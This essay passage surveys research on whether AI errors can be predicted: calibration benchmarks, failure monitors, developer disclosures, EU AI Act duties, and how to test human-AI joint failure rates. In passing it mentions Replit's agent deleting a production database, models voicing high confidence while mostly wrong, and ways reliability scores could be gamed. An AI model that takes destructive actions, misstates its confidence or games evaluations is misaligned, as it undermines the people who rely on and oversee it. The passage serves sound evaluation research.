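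Even the improvement in customer service had little practical value. For most models, accepting only the most confident results did no better than accepting results at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 benefited, and the benefit was modest. These estimates are rough because they rest on 26 tasks, and a model that fails six of them gives only six different failures to learn from. The researchers had dropped the other 24 of the original 50 tasks because of errors in the benchmark. Dropping them improved measured calibration, because an agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

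*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that the most accurate model isn't always the best calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy (82.7%), but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score (0.103). A human tester was right 70.5% of the time but had a Brier score of 0.105, which would have placed them in the top three. One tester is weak evidence about people in general. But *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) held live quiz competitions and likewise found people less accurate than models but generally better calibrated.

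Asking a model about more than its confidence may make its failures easier to predict. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that, for most models, another self-rating predicted failure better than stated confidence did. Ratings of how much effort a task required improved predictions the most when added to confidence.

A model's stated confidence can also fail to predict its errors. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested the language model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple includes on its devices for app developers. On factual questions, its average stated confidence was 98.8%, although most of its answers were wrong, and its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.47). Three other small models also did no better than about chance.

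The researchers then looked for other clues to the errors in 3,019 confident answers, recording 15 features that a user could see, such as length, readability and hedging. A program trained on these features could barely separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.55. The figure for Google's Gemma was slightly lower, at 0.54, although the researchers describe Apple's errors as harder to detect than those of any other model they tested. The result covers only the style of the answers. The researchers didn't test users, who might notice an error because they know something about the subject.

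Asking the same question several times worked much better. In a smaller test, the researchers took five answers to each factual question and withheld the result when the answers disagreed. Confident errors fell from about 57 to 5 per 100 questions. But only 28 of every 100 questions got an answer, so correct answers also fell, from about 43 to 23. The trade is worthwhile for someone who can look up the rest, but not for someone who needs an answer immediately.

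With agents, a warning also has to come early enough. Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent for its confidence after it had finished, when it might already have refunded the wrong customer. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) examines monitors for a failure in which a model repeats itself endlessly. A rule based only on response length had an almost perfect AUROC, presumably because endless repetition makes responses long. But nobody knows the full length until the response ends. Monitors with equal AUROCs also differed widely in how often they gave a warning before the failure began.

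### What developers publish and what the law requires

Developers already publish some of this information. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 included a chart showing that the model was well calibrated after its initial training but became less so with the later training that made it a better assistant. According to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model, covers made-up facts and resistance to false premises, and counts calibration as part of honesty. The model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty.

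Such results are useful, but they show the model's error rate, not the share of its errors that users miss. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands did measure a miss rate, but it didn't compare people using different models.

Users also need to know what has got worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8, with gains in areas such as coding, computer use and scientific reasoning. A developer reporting such gains could also publish the compatibility score that Bansal and colleagues proposed, give examples of the new failures, and say which kinds of task they are most common in.

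The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring providers to consider the joint system. It applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limitations, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and override or stop them. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also cover known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy.

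A provider could satisfy much of this by describing the system's limitations in a manual. None of these articles specifies a test of whether overseers can tell when the system is wrong, or a limit on the joint failure rate. The rules also depend on a system's intended use, so they don't automatically cover a general chatbot that someone uses for hiring.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties would begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

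### Whether release should depend on a test

Rabanser and colleagues want organisations to set minimum reliability scores that an agent must meet before it moves from a trial to full use, much as regulators certify aircraft. Their measures also cover whether an agent gives the same result on repeated attempts, copes with rewording and technical faults, and avoids severe harm. They argue that such tests could have revealed the weaknesses behind several known failures, including the deletion of a production database by Replit's agent. But they matched the incidents to their measures afterwards, which makes the argument easier to make, and didn't test the products as they were before the incidents.

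The main argument for such a requirement is that a buyer who looks only at accuracy may choose Model A over Model B. Rabanser and colleagues add that two models with equal accuracy can differ in the same way. A company can learn to avoid the failures of a model that fails on a fixed set of tasks, but not those of a model that fails on different tasks at every attempt.

Predictability would stop mattering if models became perfect, because a model that never fails has no failures to predict. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Higher accuracy can also outweigh predictability in imperfect models. In the opening example, any model with scattered errors and more than 98% accuracy is safer than Model B. Predictability therefore matters most when models are close in accuracy or when even rare failures are very harmful.

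How predictable a model's failures are depends on who or what is predicting them, as well as on the model. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on new benchmarks, the AUROC for predicting failures in the same set of GPT-4o answers was 0.83 with the assessor that used the 18 scales, 0.74 with a language model trained as an assessor, and 0.40 with an assessor based on word statistics. People also differ in how well they predict failures. A tax lawyer may see at once which tax questions are risky, while a client may have no idea.

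A predictability score depends heavily on whom the developer recruits as forecasters, so a developer could report results for several kinds of users and tasks instead of one score. Model accuracy similarly depends on the choice of tasks, and it is still worth measuring. But this dependence would make a minimum predictability score for release much harder to justify than a published table of results.

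Tests can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, the one for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and the one for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. A three-month study of people using Fable 5 that started on 9 June would have finished about when Fable 5.1 came out.

Automated tests can keep up better, because once a model has answered the questions, training Zhou and colleagues' assessor for it takes about four seconds on a laptop. *FailureScope* (2026) used the results of the most similar other model to predict which tasks a model would fail, with an AUROC of 0.88. This worked only for tasks that other models had already attempted, and was less reliable for older models with few results. The finding suggests that models share some failures, but not that users will recognise them.

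The version the developer tests also matters, because results for one version may be a poor guide to where another fails. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Fable won't do certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Pandey and colleagues make a similar point about Apple, whose published results cover specialised versions that outside developers can't use.

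Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could game reliability scores. Calibration is the easiest to game, because a model that always states its average accuracy is perfectly calibrated. AUROC resists this trick, but a developer could raise it by adding predictable failures. Suppose a developer made Model A fail on every task in Welsh, and these made up a tenth of its work. Users could foresee those failures perfectly, so the AUROC would rise from 0.50 to 0.84, while accuracy fell from 95% to 85.5%. If users gave the Welsh tasks to the person from the earlier example, 5.5 tasks per 100 would end up wrong instead of 5. A developer is unlikely to do this deliberately, but training a model to maximise AUROC could have a milder effect of the same kind. Reporting accuracy and the expected joint failure rate next to AUROC would reveal the added failures.

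Holding back a better model also does harm if the old one makes more mistakes in the meantime. Suppose an upgrade will either lower the joint failure rate by two percentage points or raise it by two. A test takes two weeks and always gives the right answer. Without it, the developer would release the model and take six months (26 weeks) to notice any harm. Let p be the probability that the upgrade is harmful. The test prevents more failures than it causes if

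p·26 > (1 − p)·2

which means p has to be above about 7%. If the developer would notice the harm within two weeks anyway, p has to be above 50%. Testing before release is therefore most valuable where failures stay hidden for a long time, as they can with security holes, and least valuable where users complain the same day.

A developer can reduce the harm from delay by releasing the model to a small group first, or by keeping the old version available while the test runs. It can also publish the results without making release depend on them. Buyers could then set their own limits, although a buyer who can't interpret an AUROC may still choose the model with the highest accuracy.

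Rabanser and colleagues would set stricter requirements for agents that act alone than for assistants whose output a person reviews, because the reviewer can catch errors. That seems right when reviewers do catch them, but people often miss most errors, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands. Unless the developer has measured how well reviewers catch errors, an assistant's failures may need to be as predictable as those of an agent that acts alone.

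### Testing the joint system instead

Failure predictability is only one influence on the joint failure rate. People may know which tasks are risky and still not check the model's answers, or may check them and make them worse. In the trivia tournament, players learned which agents to mute but usually did so too late. A direct comparison of people using the old and new models captures these effects, as well as complacency and persuasive errors. None of the benchmarks described here measured whether people make fewer final mistakes with the more predictable model.

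The drawback of a direct test is that it needs many tasks. A developer would need about 590 tasks with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between joint failure rates of 5% and 2%, at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing 1.2% from 1.0% would take about 43,000 with each. These figures treat every task as independent, so the developer would need more if each participant did many tasks. Joint activity testing requires fewer cases because testers deliberately include ones on which the AI does badly, but a joint failure rate from such a sample isn't the rate users would experience.

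A developer could combine the approaches by measuring the new model's error rate q on a large set of tasks without people, then measuring the miss rate m with people on tasks the model is known to get wrong. If the error rate is 2%, an ordinary sample of 1,000 tasks would contain only about 20 errors, but the developer could collect 300 errors for the second test. The second test would also need enough correct outputs to measure o, the share of them that people change to wrong answers.

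However, people who see errors in half of their tasks will probably stay more alert than people who see one error in 50, so the measured miss rate would be too low. The developer could spread the errors more thinly, but the test would then take more of the participants' time. Forecasts are less vulnerable to this problem if people make them from the question alone, before they see the model's answer, though people still need experience with the model to forecast well. Forecasts can also help explain why the joint failure rate rose after an upgrade. If users' forecasts have got worse, the developer has reason to look for a shift in the competence boundary. If the forecasts are as good as before, it is more likely that people stopped acting on them.
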